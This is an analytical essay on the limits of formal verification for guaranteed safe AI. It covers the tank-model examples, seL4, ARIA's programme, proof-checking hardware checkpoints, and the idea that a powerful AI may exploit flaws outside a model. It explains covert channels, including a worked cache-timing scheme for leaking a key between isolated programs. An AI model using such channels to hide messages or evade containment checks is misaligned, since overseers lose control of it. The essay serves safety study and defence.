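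As an algorithm, the tank controller adds no water at a reading of 92, because 92 is not less than its threshold of 90. On a real chip, the comparison is a pattern of voltages, and a damaged transistor can produce the wrong answer. An engineer can test the chip and have excellent evidence that it works, but this is the ordinary kind of evidence we have about bridges. Fetzer concluded that verification could not completely guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

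Fetzer's article caused an uproar. A bibliography, *Can Programs Be Verified?*, lists fourteen letters about it in the same journal. In one of them, *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues (1989) accused him of misrepresenting the field, which they said had never aimed for an absolute guarantee. Fetzer insisted in an online discussion that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. If both sides were sincere, they disagreed about little except the word "verification". Applied mathematics uses premises about the world, and those premises need evidence.

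Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studies aircraft accidents, thought Fetzer was simply wrong. In *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) refutes in a few lines the claim that no running program can be proved to meet any specification. Every program, on any machine, meets a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", and the proof takes one step. The refutation works, but the guarantee is vacuous, meaning that it is true but promises nothing of value.

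Ladkin gives a better answer in an earlier paper, *Limiting Program Verification*, where he replaces the specification P with "either the hardware has failed or P". A broken transistor no longer makes the claim false. The new claim is also useful, because if P fails, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer.

The same device is much less useful for omitted variables. "Either something outside the model has interfered or the level stays below 95" is true of the tank whether or not the old pipe is behind the wall. A hardware engineer can test a circuit board, but "something outside the model" doesn't identify anything to test. The clause is McCarthy's "unless something prevents it", and without a further assumption that nothing does, it gives no reason to expect that the tank won't overflow.

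### Whether leaving things out makes a model false

Ladkin wrote that earlier paper against Smith, mainly to dispute the idea that abstraction distorts. Smith had written that every act of conceptualization does "a certain amount of violence to its subject matter". Ladkin replies that leaving something out is not the same as getting it wrong. If he says that his jacket is red, the statement is true whatever the jacket's size and wherever its pockets are. Someone who counts five eggs in a basket is reporting a fact about the basket without distorting it.

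This view seems right for statements about how things are at a given moment. "There are five eggs in the basket" is true whether or not there is a fox outside, but the truth of "There will be five eggs in the basket tomorrow" may depend on the fox. Safety models make predictions like the second statement. The tank's rule L′ = L − 3 is one, so its truth depends on things it doesn't mention.

Ladkin also adapts an argument from the philosopher George Berkeley that if we had access to the world only through models, we could never tell whether a model resembled it. Sometimes we can tell, as when we compare a model aircraft with the real one. So we have some access to the world without a model, and in some cases we could write the specification directly about the world. Smith would probably accept much of this, since he thinks that action gives feedback on how good a model is. But we can compare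 a model only with the parts of the world that somebody has looked at, and the engineer in the tank example has never looked behind the wall.

Ladkin concedes almost all of the argument about requirements. He agrees that a proof does not guarantee that a program will do what its users intend, and adds that nearly everyone in software engineering accepts this. He believes that some systems, such as those that do pure mathematics, can have requirements known to be right, but he does not include missile warning or drug delivery among them.

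### Fodor on relevance

Smith's refrigerator suggests that the list of relevant conditions is very long. Jerry Fodor thinks we can't set a limit to it in advance. He argues from how scientists decide what to believe. Any fact may turn out to bear on any other, so a discovery in botany could count against a theory in astronomy if someone found the connection. Nobody can say beforehand which facts are safe to ignore, and anyone who tried to check them all would never finish. Fodor compared this to Hamlet's problem of knowing when to stop thinking.

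Fodor's claim is about evidence, whereas a transition rule describes causes. The colour of the tank cannot raise the water level, and water can only arrive by some physical route. A modeller can therefore rule out most of the universe as a cause, which makes Fodor's claim less alarming than it sounds. However, the modeller still has to find out which routes exist, and almost anything can be evidence of that. An old planning map or a damp patch in the building next door might reveal the second pipe.

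Fodor's "fridgeon" example illustrates a separate point, that the law of inertia depends on a well-chosen vocabulary. Even a sensible variable can cause trouble. Let M be the water that the tank started with, plus whatever has come in through the known inlet, minus whatever has gone out through the known drain. Whenever the controller closes the inlet and drains 3 units, the rule M′ = M − 3 is true, even if the old pipe is pouring water in, because M doesn't count that water. But whether the tank overflows depends on the actual amount of water, L, which can be too high while M is low. An engineer who doesn't know about the pipe will think that M and L are the same quantity and use one symbol for both.

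### The Perseverance lander

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have repeated Smith's argument with newer examples. Andrew Dickson's 2024 version starts from the point that a proof applies to systems of symbols, not to the world. His best case is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that bugs within the lander's software would not make it fail. The guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit or defective transistor in the lander's computer, which is the gap that Fetzer described.

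Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If verification had removed every software failure and changed nothing else, the failure rate would have dropped from about 50% to about 40%. That is a useful improvement, but it is a long way from a guarantee that the lander will land. (The figures describe the historical record, so they are a poor estimate of the odds for Perseverance itself.)

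He also asks how a buyer would know that a proof applies to the particular machine they bought. A proof that a DNA synthesizer cannot make a dangerous sequence describes its design, but the machine on the bench may have a manufacturing defect or a back door. Dickson concludes that such a proof would need to be accompanied by continuous physical inspection, a burden that the phrase "provably safe" obscures.

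Dickson also argues more generally that proofs that cars can't crash or that drones can't hurt anyone would be worth a great deal of money. None exist, so he infers that they are not practical. Their absence is good evidence that such proofs are hard to get, but weaker evidence about the future, because part of the difficulty has been the expert labour they require, and AI systems can supply some of that labour. Dickson's answer is that AI helps mainly with finding proofs, while the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling and specification, so a proof that takes less labour still covers only what the model's author listed.

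Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted, makes a similar argument in a talk called "Formal Verification is Overrated", noting among other points that reality is complicated and partly unknown. He has since complained more sharply that advocates of the programme talk about closed, well-understood domains when discussing whether it is feasible, but explain its importance by the need for rigorous guarantees on present and near-future AI, which people mostly use in open domains such as conversation. He also thinks that a plan to monitor for surprises fits poorly with the claim to have a guarantee.

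Both men still see a use for formal methods. Dickson expects them to make cars and drones safer and wants AI developers to verify their code. Hatfield-Dodds considers current safety practice inadequate and would like formal tools to extend it.

### Every method rests on assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues gave the standard reply, which is that every way of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. Nora Ammann, a co-author, defended this reply at length in 2025. She accepts that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that it isn't clear that guaranteed safe AI needs more assumptions than other approaches, or more doubtful ones, and that people can inspect and improve assumptions that are written down.

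Different methods rest on different assumptions. Suppose the engineer fills the real tank and runs the controller for a week. If the old pipe is flowing during that week, the tank overflows, and the engineer learns that something is wrong without having thought of a pipe. The test includes every omitted variable that is active at the time. But relying on the test means assuming that next year will be like the test week, so it misses a pipe that flows only after heavy rain. A proof covers every week that the model describes, including very unusual ones, but only on the assumption that the list is complete.

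At Thule, the designers had nearly three years between the written requirement and the first day of operation and did not allow for the moon, but the omission came to light after four days of use.

However, this kind of testing is acceptable only when the first failure is survivable. Smith himself pointed out that nobody could ever test the ten million lines of code proposed for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile shield, in the war they were meant for. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, argues that a proof doesn't make a complex system safe, but that a complex system without one is probably unsafe, because powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every flaw. If he is right, the critics have shown that a proof is not enough, but not that it is unnecessary. His argument also implies that omissions are more dangerous, since an AI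 system that finds every flaw might find the ones outside the model too.

### Adequate without being complete

The other reply is that a model can leave things out as long as it is right about what the specification mentions. Ammann's example is a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. The prediction can be true even though the model gives no exact temperature. She also describes a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot that learned to play entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, and by her account this was good enough for the robot to beat most human players.

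Smith would have no quarrel with the robot. He says himself that a model fails to match the world in indefinitely many ways, and that the moon mattered because the mismatch was in a relevant one. But the engineers know that three springs are enough because the robot went on to play real matches. Ammann concedes that the simulation has no certified limit on its error. And a claim that the temperature stays below 50, although it is vague about the temperature, still depends on there being no heater that the author has missed. An inexact claim is easier to make true than an exact one, but it can be false for the same reason. (Dickson and Ammann have a long disagreement about how much of the human body a model would need in order to rule out a dangerous virus, and it turns on the same point.)

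Ammann answers Hatfield-Dodds's complaint by narrowing the claim. She says the approach is best suited to domains that science understands well and that are not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Smith drew up a similar list in 1985 of "systematic" domains, where the relevant objects and relationships are already well defined, such as warehouse inventories and the flight paths of landing aircraft. He added that the unforeseeable happens even there, which is why the systems that land aircraft combine computers with people.

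## The view that the system can be built to match a closed model

Some of Smith's systematic domains are tidy because people keep them that way. An inventory describes a warehouse well partly because the staff label every box and let goods in and out through a few doors. Engineers can likewise deliberately build a system so that almost nothing affects it except what the model already lists, instead of extending the model to cover everything that might affect the system. For example, an engineer worried about hidden pipes could move the tank to a bare room with one pipe in and one pipe out.

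Chip makers already work this way, as Steve Omohundro has pointed out in defending guaranteed safe AI. They follow design rules, such as a minimum distance between neighbouring wires, and in return they can predict a chip's behaviour from a much simpler model than the full physics of silicon. (A transistor isn't really a switch, but manufacturers take care to make ones that behave like switches.)

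### Checkpoints and approved lists

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to extend this practice to any equipment that a powerful AI system could use to cause harm. They propose secure hardware that checks each action against a formal specification before it happens. For example, a graphics processor would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, and a drone wouldn't take off without one. They apply the idea to a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make its DNA, and spread it by drone. The design software, the processors, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each have a checkpoint that could stop the plot.

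Whoever wants the action has to supply the proof. The hardware only has to check the proof, which takes little computation, so an untrusted AI system can do the harder work of finding it. However intelligent the system is, it can't produce a valid proof of a false theorem.

A checkpoint also turns the closed-world assumption from a guess into a rule. Someone who finds no flight to Oslo in Reiter's timetable concludes that there isn't one, and may be wrong. But a DNA synthesizer built to make only the sequences on an approved list won't make a sequence that is missing from it. This makes omissions much less dangerous. If the list's author forgets a harmless sequence, a biologist can't order it, whereas the tank may overflow if the author of its model forgets a pipe.

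Omohundro has since said that, under the DNA proposal, a biosafety board would decide which sequences are safe, and formal methods would only ensure that no AI system could get the machine to make anything else. In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted biochemical design software to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans". The later, narrower claim is far more believable because proving it requires a model of only the machine, not the human body.

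However, this leaves the hardest judgement to the board. Suppose the board approves 1,000 short fragments one at a time, and a customer can join ten of them in any order, with repeats. That allows 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible products, none of which the board has reviewed. The machine's model also doesn't represent what customers do with the DNA after delivery. The board could shorten the list to reduce the danger, but an empty list makes the guarantee vacuous, and biologists who study new sequences need ones that no board has seen.

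### What the laws of physics can close

A checkpoint is a physical object, so someone could open the box and bypass the checking chip. Omohundro accepts this. He says that proofs about software are enough if an attacker can reach the machine only through its digital channels, but that physical attacks require a model of the device and proofs that go beyond today's common practice. Tegmark and Omohundro want it to be as impossible for compliant hardware to run forbidden code as it is to build a perpetual motion machine, and the obvious foundation for such a guarantee is physics.

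Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At Level 4, the model comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. An abstraction is sound if it allows everything the more detailed system can do.

Suppose the tank model records the level only in whole units, so that 91 stands for any level from 91 up to 92. Suppose also that the laws of fluid flow give a drain of between 2.8 and 3 units a step, depending on the pressure. After one step, a tank recorded at 91 is between 88 and 89.2. A rule that takes 91 to 88 is unsound, because the detailed level might be 89.1. A rule that takes 91 to either 88 or 89 is sound, so if no sequence of steps under that rule leads to an overflow, none does in the detailed model either.

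The detailed model also has to be right. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that although physics is unfinished, there is good reason to think its best theories are completely accurate in certain domains. Quantum gravity, for example, seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. The specification would have to require the system to stay within the domains where the theories are known to be accurate. They see the enormous amount of computation as the main obstacle and hope to reduce it by layering approximations, much like scientists model fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms.

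Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), objects that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised. This objection seems weak for ordinary equipment, since bridges designed with Newton's mechanics were no less safe after Einstein's theory replaced it. It is stronger for a system that might discover the revision before we do.

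Omohundro (2024), in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, complained that sceptics misunderstand how fundamental physics and experimental data combine to produce engineering models. Jobst Heitzig replied with much the same objection as Smith's, that a proof is only ever about a model. He is right, but physics can make it much easier to check that the model fits the world.

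Water is conserved, so the amount in the tank changes only by what crosses the tank's boundary. Without this law, a modeller who writes the rule L′ = L − 3 has to claim that nothing in the world adds water except the known inlet. With it, the modeller only has to claim that the tank has no openings except the ones in the model. An inspector can check that by walking round the tank, and would find the old pipe where it enters. The best argument for deriving models from physics is probably that it replaces a claim about the whole world with a claim about a boundary.

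The argument works because water is conserved. No such law keeps a level sensor accurate, so the sensor that reads 10 too low is as much of a problem as before. A sealed box does not keep information in either, since heat, sound and radio waves can all carry it through a wall.

Level 5 uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in all possible worlds. Few useful claims hold that widely. No controller can keep the tank from overflowing in every world, because in some of them water pours in faster than the drain can remove it. But the claim that the control program never orders a sequence that is not on the list concerns only the program, so it can be true whatever the weather or the customer does. It still depends on Fetzer's premise that the physical chip runs the program as written. A checkpoint with an approved list comes closer to Level 5 than most safety measures because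 its guarantee covers only the machine's output.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known attempt to build software that fits a closed model is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware and controls what every other program can reach, so it is a natural place to check their access. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed to be the first formal proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel is functionally correct, meaning that its code always does what its specification says. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, the low-level language closest to what the processor runs.

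The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C program is what runs. The team used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to prove that the C program does only what the executable specification allows, and that this in turn does only what the abstract specification allows. Any claim of the form {P} C {Q} that is true of the abstract specification is therefore also true of the C program. This is the same idea as a sound abstraction, but the most detailed level is C code instead of the laws of physics.

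Klein and colleagues designed a new kernel that would be easier to prove things about, instead of trying to prove an existing one correct. It runs on a single processor with interrupts mostly switched off, so the proof rarely has to cover one piece of kernel code interrupting another. Device drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs. Other programs also decide how to share out memory, so the proof has to cover only the kernel's mechanism for handing it over. According to the paper, the kernel still performs about as well as other fast kernels in its family.

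The seL4 proof took a great deal of work. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, reports about 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 for every line of C, and about 11 person-years of effort specific to seL4. ARIA reports about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code but doesn't explain what that effort includes. Its line count also slightly overstates how much code was verified, because it includes the assembler, which the 2009 proof assumed was correct.

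Klein and colleagues list that assumption along with several others. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* describes what has changed since.

| Assumed correct in 2009 | Position since |
|---|---|
| Compiler | An automatic tool checks the compiled code on supported processors, so users no longer have to trust the compiler or linker |
| Assembly code | Still an assumption, backed by thorough manual review |
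| Boot code | Still an assumption, backed by thorough manual review |
| Management of caches | Still an assumption, backed by thorough manual review |
| Hardware | Still an assumption |

The proof needs a further assumption about devices that write directly to memory. A network card may be able to do this without going through the processor, so the barriers that the kernel sets up in the processor don't stop it. Anyone who wants the proof to apply has to switch off this access, trust the devices that use it, or confine them with separate hardware.

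These assumptions are much better than "nothing outside the model interferes", because each one is about something specific that an engineer can examine. Researchers knew the compiler was on the list, so they built a tool to check its output and took the compiler off.

Klein and colleagues write that they "can predict precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation", but their assumptions don't mention time. In a proof of functional correctness, how the kernel behaves means what it does to the listed variables, which don't include execution time.

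### Covert channels and time

The computer scientist Butler Lampson explained in 1973 why time matters. He asked how someone who runs another person's program on private data can be sure that the program won't leak the data. An operating system can block the program from writing the data to a file or sending it in a message. But the program might also use something that nobody intended for communication, which Lampson called a covert channel. For example, it could lock and unlock a file while an accomplice program keeps trying to open it, and each attempt would tell the accomplice one bit. Or it could vary how heavily it uses the disk, and an accomplice running at the same time could notice the change in its own speed.

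Lampson's remedy was to make the program's use of every covert channel follow a pattern chosen by the data's owner, even if the operating system has to slow the program down or generate pointless disk traffic. This closes the system by design, but only for channels that somebody has already thought of.

A model of an operating system can represent the file lock, because the lock is part of the computer's state. It can't represent the change in speed unless it also describes time. The seL4 team later proved that the kernel controls the flow of information between programs. Such a proof compares two runs that differ only in data that must be kept from program B, and shows that B observes the same thing in both. Only the variables listed in the model count as observations. If B receives the same values slightly later in one run, the two runs are still identical in the model, so the proof holds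 even though the delay can reveal something about the data.

The cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, is a common channel for leaking information between programs. Suppose programs A and B take turns on one processor and A wants to send B a secret bit. If the bit is 1, A reads enough memory to push B's data out of the cache. If it is 0, A does nothing. B then reads its own data and times the read. A slow read means 1 and a fast read means 0. No value in B's memory has changed. With 1,000 turns a second, A could send a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second. Noise offers little protection. If B guessed each bit correctly only 75% of the time, each turn would still carry about 0.19 bits of information, and with suitable error correction the key would take about two seconds to send.

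In 2019, Qian Ge, Yuval Yarom, Tom Chothia and Gernot Heiser proposed a defence called time protection and built it into an experimental version of seL4. When the processor switches from one program's partition to another's, the kernel clears the small caches and other records of recent activity inside the processor. It gives each partition its own section of the larger shared cache and its own copy of the kernel's code. Clearing a cache takes longer when the previous program has changed more of it, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next program.

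To measure the leaks on Arm and x86 processors, they ran a sender in one partition and a receiver in another, and estimated how much information the receiver's timings carried about the sender's actions. They then repeated the estimate with the timings randomly shuffled, to see how large an apparent leak noise alone could produce. Time protection closed or greatly reduced the channels they tested, and slowed the system modestly. How well it worked depended on whether the processor let the kernel reset all of the relevant internal state. They left out competition for the memory bus between programs on different cores, because the hardware offered no way to partition the bus.

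In 2020 Nils Wistoff and colleagues tried the same defence on an open-source processor against five known timing channels. They found it slow and incomplete without help from the hardware, but adding a single instruction that clears the processor's internal state let the kernel close all five. In 2023 Robert Sison, Scott Buckley and others published a machine-checked formal account of time protection and proved it for a generic model of an operating system. Their model lists the parts of the hardware whose state can affect timing, and the proof shows that one program can't influence another's timing through them. This doesn't require predicting how long anything takes.

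That improves on a model with no symbol for time, but the list of hardware parts has to be complete. Manufacturers of commercial processors don't publish everything that affects timing, so an outsider can't easily check the list. The open-source design is easier to check, which is another reason to build the machine to suit the model.

### Why ARIA turned to cybersecurity

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards this kind of system. According to ARIA, the programme's original aim, set out in its early 2024 thesis, was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in business and safety-critical domains, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. The May 2026 thesis makes cybersecurity the initial focus for applications. ARIA's stated reasons do not include the physical world being too hard to model, though the change could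 be read as an admission of that.

ARIA changed its Safeguarded AI programme mainly because of the speed of AI progress. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Many of the capabilities the programme had planned to pay for now seemed likely to arrive anyway. He also thought the programme had to make a difference sooner, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building mathematical tools. It also concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and decided to work on society's resilience instead.

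The physical demonstrations were meant to show a safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chat service. They rested on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available, which ARIA says progress has falsified. ARIA cancelled a planned second call for proposals on physical systems, but the first-phase projects continue to their scheduled end.

Cybersecurity also had its own attractions. ARIA cites AI systems that find serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. There was already some evidence that formal methods could help. In HACMS, an American defence research programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The effort needed to write proofs had held formal methods back, but AI may reduce that effort. In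 one benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a system for the language Rust and 27% in Lean. The models were given the specifications, so these figures don't measure the difficulty of deciding what to prove.

ARIA has since backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. As the tools mature, it intends to move on to physical systems in fields such as energy, transport and medical devices. Dalrymple's remark about feedback suggests that software is easier to work on, which is a reason to start there but doesn't show that physical models fail.

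### Where a list can be complete

ARIA makes a good argument that "pure cyber" attacks, those made by "sending bits through wires", have a bounded attack surface that can in principle be fully described. One of its suggested targets is a verified server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines. Everything that can arrive at a digital port is a string of bytes, so a proof that lets the attacker send any bytes can cover every possible message, including attacks that nobody has imagined. The designers of the radar at Thule, by contrast, had to specify in advance what kinds of object might send back an echo.

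The port limits which messages can be sent, but not who might have sent them. Another suggested target for proof is a program that decides which devices may join a private network. The proof would establish that only authorised devices can connect, but it would assume that identities are issued correctly. If an employee gives a password to a thief, the thief's device counts as authorised in the model.

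ARIA acknowledges this limit. Its definition of pure cyber excludes social engineering (tricking people into giving access), misconfigured systems, tampering with suppliers, and physical side channels. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the cost comes from routes that these proofs would not close. It also warns that a specification may be incomplete and the description of the attacker may omit real routes, so an independent team will spend one week of every eight-week cycle trying to break what the others have verified.

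Tegmark and Omohundro tell a story that illustrates a similar point about people, although they use it to show how poor security is. They write that for 15 years the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. The Air Force has denied this. If the story is true, the lock may have worked perfectly, since a specification that it opens only for the correct code does not cover whether anyone could guess that code.

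Small devices are the other promising case. A lock, a synthesizer or a pump controller has few parts and few openings, and its owner can seal it in a case and inspect the case. But the guarantee covers only that device. Verifying one synthesizer doesn't stop someone from using another that has no checkpoint, so Tegmark and Omohundro want global standards for all powerful hardware. Their proposal therefore depends on governments and manufacturers as much as on mathematics.

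Open environments are much harder to match to a closed model. Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers can write adequate models by hand where the surroundings are known or controllable, as with aircraft controllers, but perhaps not for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. They suggest using strong models for the engineered parts and weaker ones for people, such as models that allow any of several human behaviours.

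People are hard to exclude from a system's environment even when all contact with them passes through a digital channel. A checkpoint could restrict a chatbot to approved replies, and that might work for a machine that reports train times. But a chatbot is useful because it can write replies that nobody has approved in advance, and whether a reply does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. Railways are a middle case. A railway company can fence its track and control every train on it, so its model has far fewer kinds of obstacle to cover than a model for a car on a public road. People still climb the fences, though, so trains need brakes that work when that happens.

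## The view that a bounded error term can stand in for what is missing

A bridge designer chooses a limit on how hard the ground may shake and shows that the bridge will stand under any shaking up to that limit, without modelling the faults below or predicting the next earthquake. A formal safety model can likewise include an error term for whatever it leaves out. The term may take any value within a disturbance bound, a stated limit on how far an unmodelled influence may push a listed variable in one step. The verifier then has to prove that the specification holds for all of those values.

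### From the model to the real system

The method rests on a short argument. Let r be a run of the real system, meaning the sequence of states it passes through, and let h(r) be the same run described only in the listed variables. For the tank, h keeps the water level at each step and discards everything else. Let M be the set of runs that the model allows, and S the set of runs that meet the specification. There are two premises:

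- coverage: for every real run r, h(r) is in M;
- verification: every run in M is in S.

It follows that h(r) is in S for every real run r. In words, if the model allows everything the real system does, and everything the model allows is safe, then the real system is safe, as far as the listed variables can express safety. Smith complained that a proof relates a program only to a model, but here the coverage premise connects the model to the world.

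To establish coverage, it is enough to check that every real starting state corresponds to a starting state of the model and that every real step corresponds to a step the transition rule allows. Induction then extends coverage to whole runs, so they don't have to be checked one at a time. M must contain every real run, but it may also contain any number of runs that never happen.

Dalrymple and colleagues define a sound abstraction by the same kind of condition, in a footnote. Let f be the detailed dynamics, g the dynamics of the simpler model, and a the relation that links each detailed state to the simpler states that describe it. With a semicolon for "and then", the condition is

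f ; a ⪯ a ; g

The left side takes a detailed step and then describes the result. The right side describes the starting state and then takes a step in the simpler model. The symbol ⪯ means that the right side allows everything that can come out of the left. In the tank that records whole units, a level of 91.9 that loses 2.8 falls to 89.1, which the model records as 89. Going the other way, the model records 91.9 as 91, and its rule takes 91 to either 88 or 89. Since 89 is among the results, the model covers this step. (The footnote's version also handles probabilities, which the tank doesn't need.)

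Ammann explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* why a bounded error term can work without a detailed model. She separates accuracy from exactness, which correspond respectively to soundness and completeness in logic. A model is sound if everything that follows from it is true, and complete if everything true follows from it. A safety guarantee, such as her claim that a temperature will stay below 50, needs only soundness.

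The argument applies only to claims that each run satisfies or violates on its own. It does not establish that something can happen, since a loose model may allow the tank to fill to 80 when the real inlet is too weak to fill it that far. It also fails for claims that compare runs, like seL4's claim about information flow. Loosening a model makes a claim about overflow safer, but it can hide a leak of secret information. Suppose a model allows program B to read either 0 or 1, whatever the secret bit is. B's possible readings are then the same for both values of the secret, so in the model B learns nothing. A real machine that always shows B the secret bit stays within what the model allows, yet it leaks the secret.

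### How much inflow the tank can take

Suppose the engineer still knows nothing about the old pipe but wants to allow for surprises. They add a term d for water from any unlisted source, which may be any number from 0 to w at each step:

- if L < 90, then L′ = L + u + d, where u is any number from 0 to 5;
- if L ≥ 90, then L′ = L − 3 + d.

If w is at most 3, a tank that starts below 90 stays below 95 + w. When the level is below 90, one step adds at most 5 + w, so the next level is below 95 + w. When the level is 90 or above, the drain removes 3 and the extra inflow adds at most 3, so the level does not rise. With w = 3, the level stays below 98.

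The proof doesn't depend on where the water comes from. It covers the old pipe, rain through the roof, and a hose that a cleaner left running, as long as together they add at most 3 units a step. They may start and stop in any pattern.

The guarantee fails when the inflow is above 3. With a constant inflow of 4 and the inlet fully open, a level of 89.9 rises to 98.9, 99.9 and then 100.9. With an inflow of 3.1, the level reaches 98.0 after one step and then rises by 0.1 a step, so it passes 100 on the twenty-second step.

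Because the original proof had 5 units to spare, the tank can absorb an inflow of 5 units once, and the drain then has time to bring the level back down. The same inflow at every step would eventually make the tank overflow, since the drain removes only 3 units per step. Lowering the controller's threshold from 90 to 50 would delay the overflow but not prevent it. A bigger drain would raise the tolerance, and the engineer can learn this from the proof before anyone finds a pipe that the model left out.

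### Sensors, leaks and the limits of the error term

The other two omissions from the tank model behave differently when an error term has to stand in for them. If the sensor reads 10 too low and the real water level L is 99.9, the reading is 89.9, so the controller adds 5 and the level rises to 104.9. The model without the error term drains 3 instead and predicts 96.9. The difference is 8, so the faulty sensor has the same effect on the model's error as an extra inflow of 8 units. Covering the fault with the error term would require w = 8, and the verifier would reject the claim.

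The verifier would also reject the claim for a sensor that reads only 1 too low, although this fault is harmless. At a real level of 90.5 the reading is 89.5, and the controller adds 5 instead of draining 3. The difference is 8 again, but the level never reaches 96. The verifier rejects the claim because d may take its worst value at any level, whereas the sensor changes the controller's action only in a narrow band just above the threshold. If the engineer gives the offset its own symbol e and has the controller compare L − e with 90, the verifier can prove the tank safe for any e from 0 to 5. An error term can stand in for an unlisted variable, but it can make the verifier reject systems that it could prove safe if the variable were listed.

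The leak into groundwater makes d negative, but the proof still holds because it uses only the upper limit on d. No choice of w would let the model represent the poisoned well, because d is an amount of water in the tank and can't describe contamination.

Two limits remain for any choice of w. First, no proof inside the model can establish the coverage premise, because the verifier gives the same result whether or not the building has a large hidden pipe. The error term replaces the assumption that there is no second inflow with the assumption that unlisted inflows never exceed 3 units. This new assumption is much weaker and easier to believe, but it still needs evidence about the building.

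The other limit is that the specification can use only the listed variables. The conclusion is about h(r), the run as those variables describe it, so it cannot rule out a harm that h discards. The conclusion also depends on what the variables refer to. If L refers to the sensor's reading instead of the water level, coverage holds for the faulty tank without an error term, even though the tank overflows.

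### Working out what a system can reach

Engineers usually apply disturbance bounds through reachability analysis, in which they calculate every state a system could reach under any allowed disturbance and check that none violates the specification. With w = 3, a tank that starts at any level below 90 can reach any level below 98 after one step. The next step gives the same set, so the level will always stay below 98. With w = 4, the upper limit is 99, 100 and 101 after the first three steps, so the tank can overflow at the third.

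Whether such a set stays small depends on how the system responds to a push. Take a single quantity x that starts at 0 and follows the rule x′ = ax + d, where a is positive and d is between −w and w. After n steps, the size of x is at most

w × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹).

If a is 0.9, each step shrinks the effect of earlier disturbances and the total never exceeds 10w. A room that slowly returns to the temperature outside behaves like this. If a is 1.1, earlier disturbances grow, as when someone tries to balance a broom on their palm without moving their hand. The total can then reach about 6w after 5 steps and more than 1,100w after 50. The same bound on each step therefore gives a useful guarantee for the room but not for the broom. A good controller makes the second kind of system behave like the first, as a person does by moving their hand to keep the broom upright. Where that isn't possible,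 a guarantee over a short period may still be useful, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving an AI system safe for a limited time and then verifying it again.

The calculation also makes the result more conservative. In a realistic system the reachable set can have a complicated shape, so the software encloses it in a simpler one, such as a box. The corners of the box contain states that the model doesn't allow. The result is still sound, but the next step starts from the whole box, so the excess can build up.

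### Allowing for anything a person might do

People are the hardest part of most environments to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that was both highly accurate and understandable, and they note that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose using a nondeterministic model instead, so that the verifier has to prove that the specification holds for every combination of behaviours the model allows.

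A bounded error term works well where individual choices average out. An electricity grid operator doesn't need to know when any one household will boil a kettle. It can let total demand vary within a range, which can be fairly narrow because a million households rarely act together. Ammann thinks the approach suits problems like this much better than those that depend on what a particular person does.

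A robot that moves among pedestrians has the second kind of problem. Suppose a person can walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres a second. After half a second they are within 0.75 metres of where they started, which a robot can easily allow for. After two seconds they could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 3 metres, an area of about 28 square metres. A robot that must avoid every place the person might be soon has nowhere to go. No plan can rule out contact entirely, since someone can walk into a parked robot. Designers often settle for the weaker requirement that the robot be standing still if anyone touches it.

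The most difficult case is persuasion. In the discussion below Ammann's post, one reader asked how anybody could over-approximate human psychology well enough to guarantee that an AI system doesn't exploit it. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from any attack that carries fewer than N bits of information. Ammann had already described a way to count the bits. If the system must prove both that its answer is correct and that no other answer would be, its only choice is whether to answer or decline. The system therefore chooses at most one bit per question, however long the answer is, so under that assumption a person could safely ask fewer than N questions.

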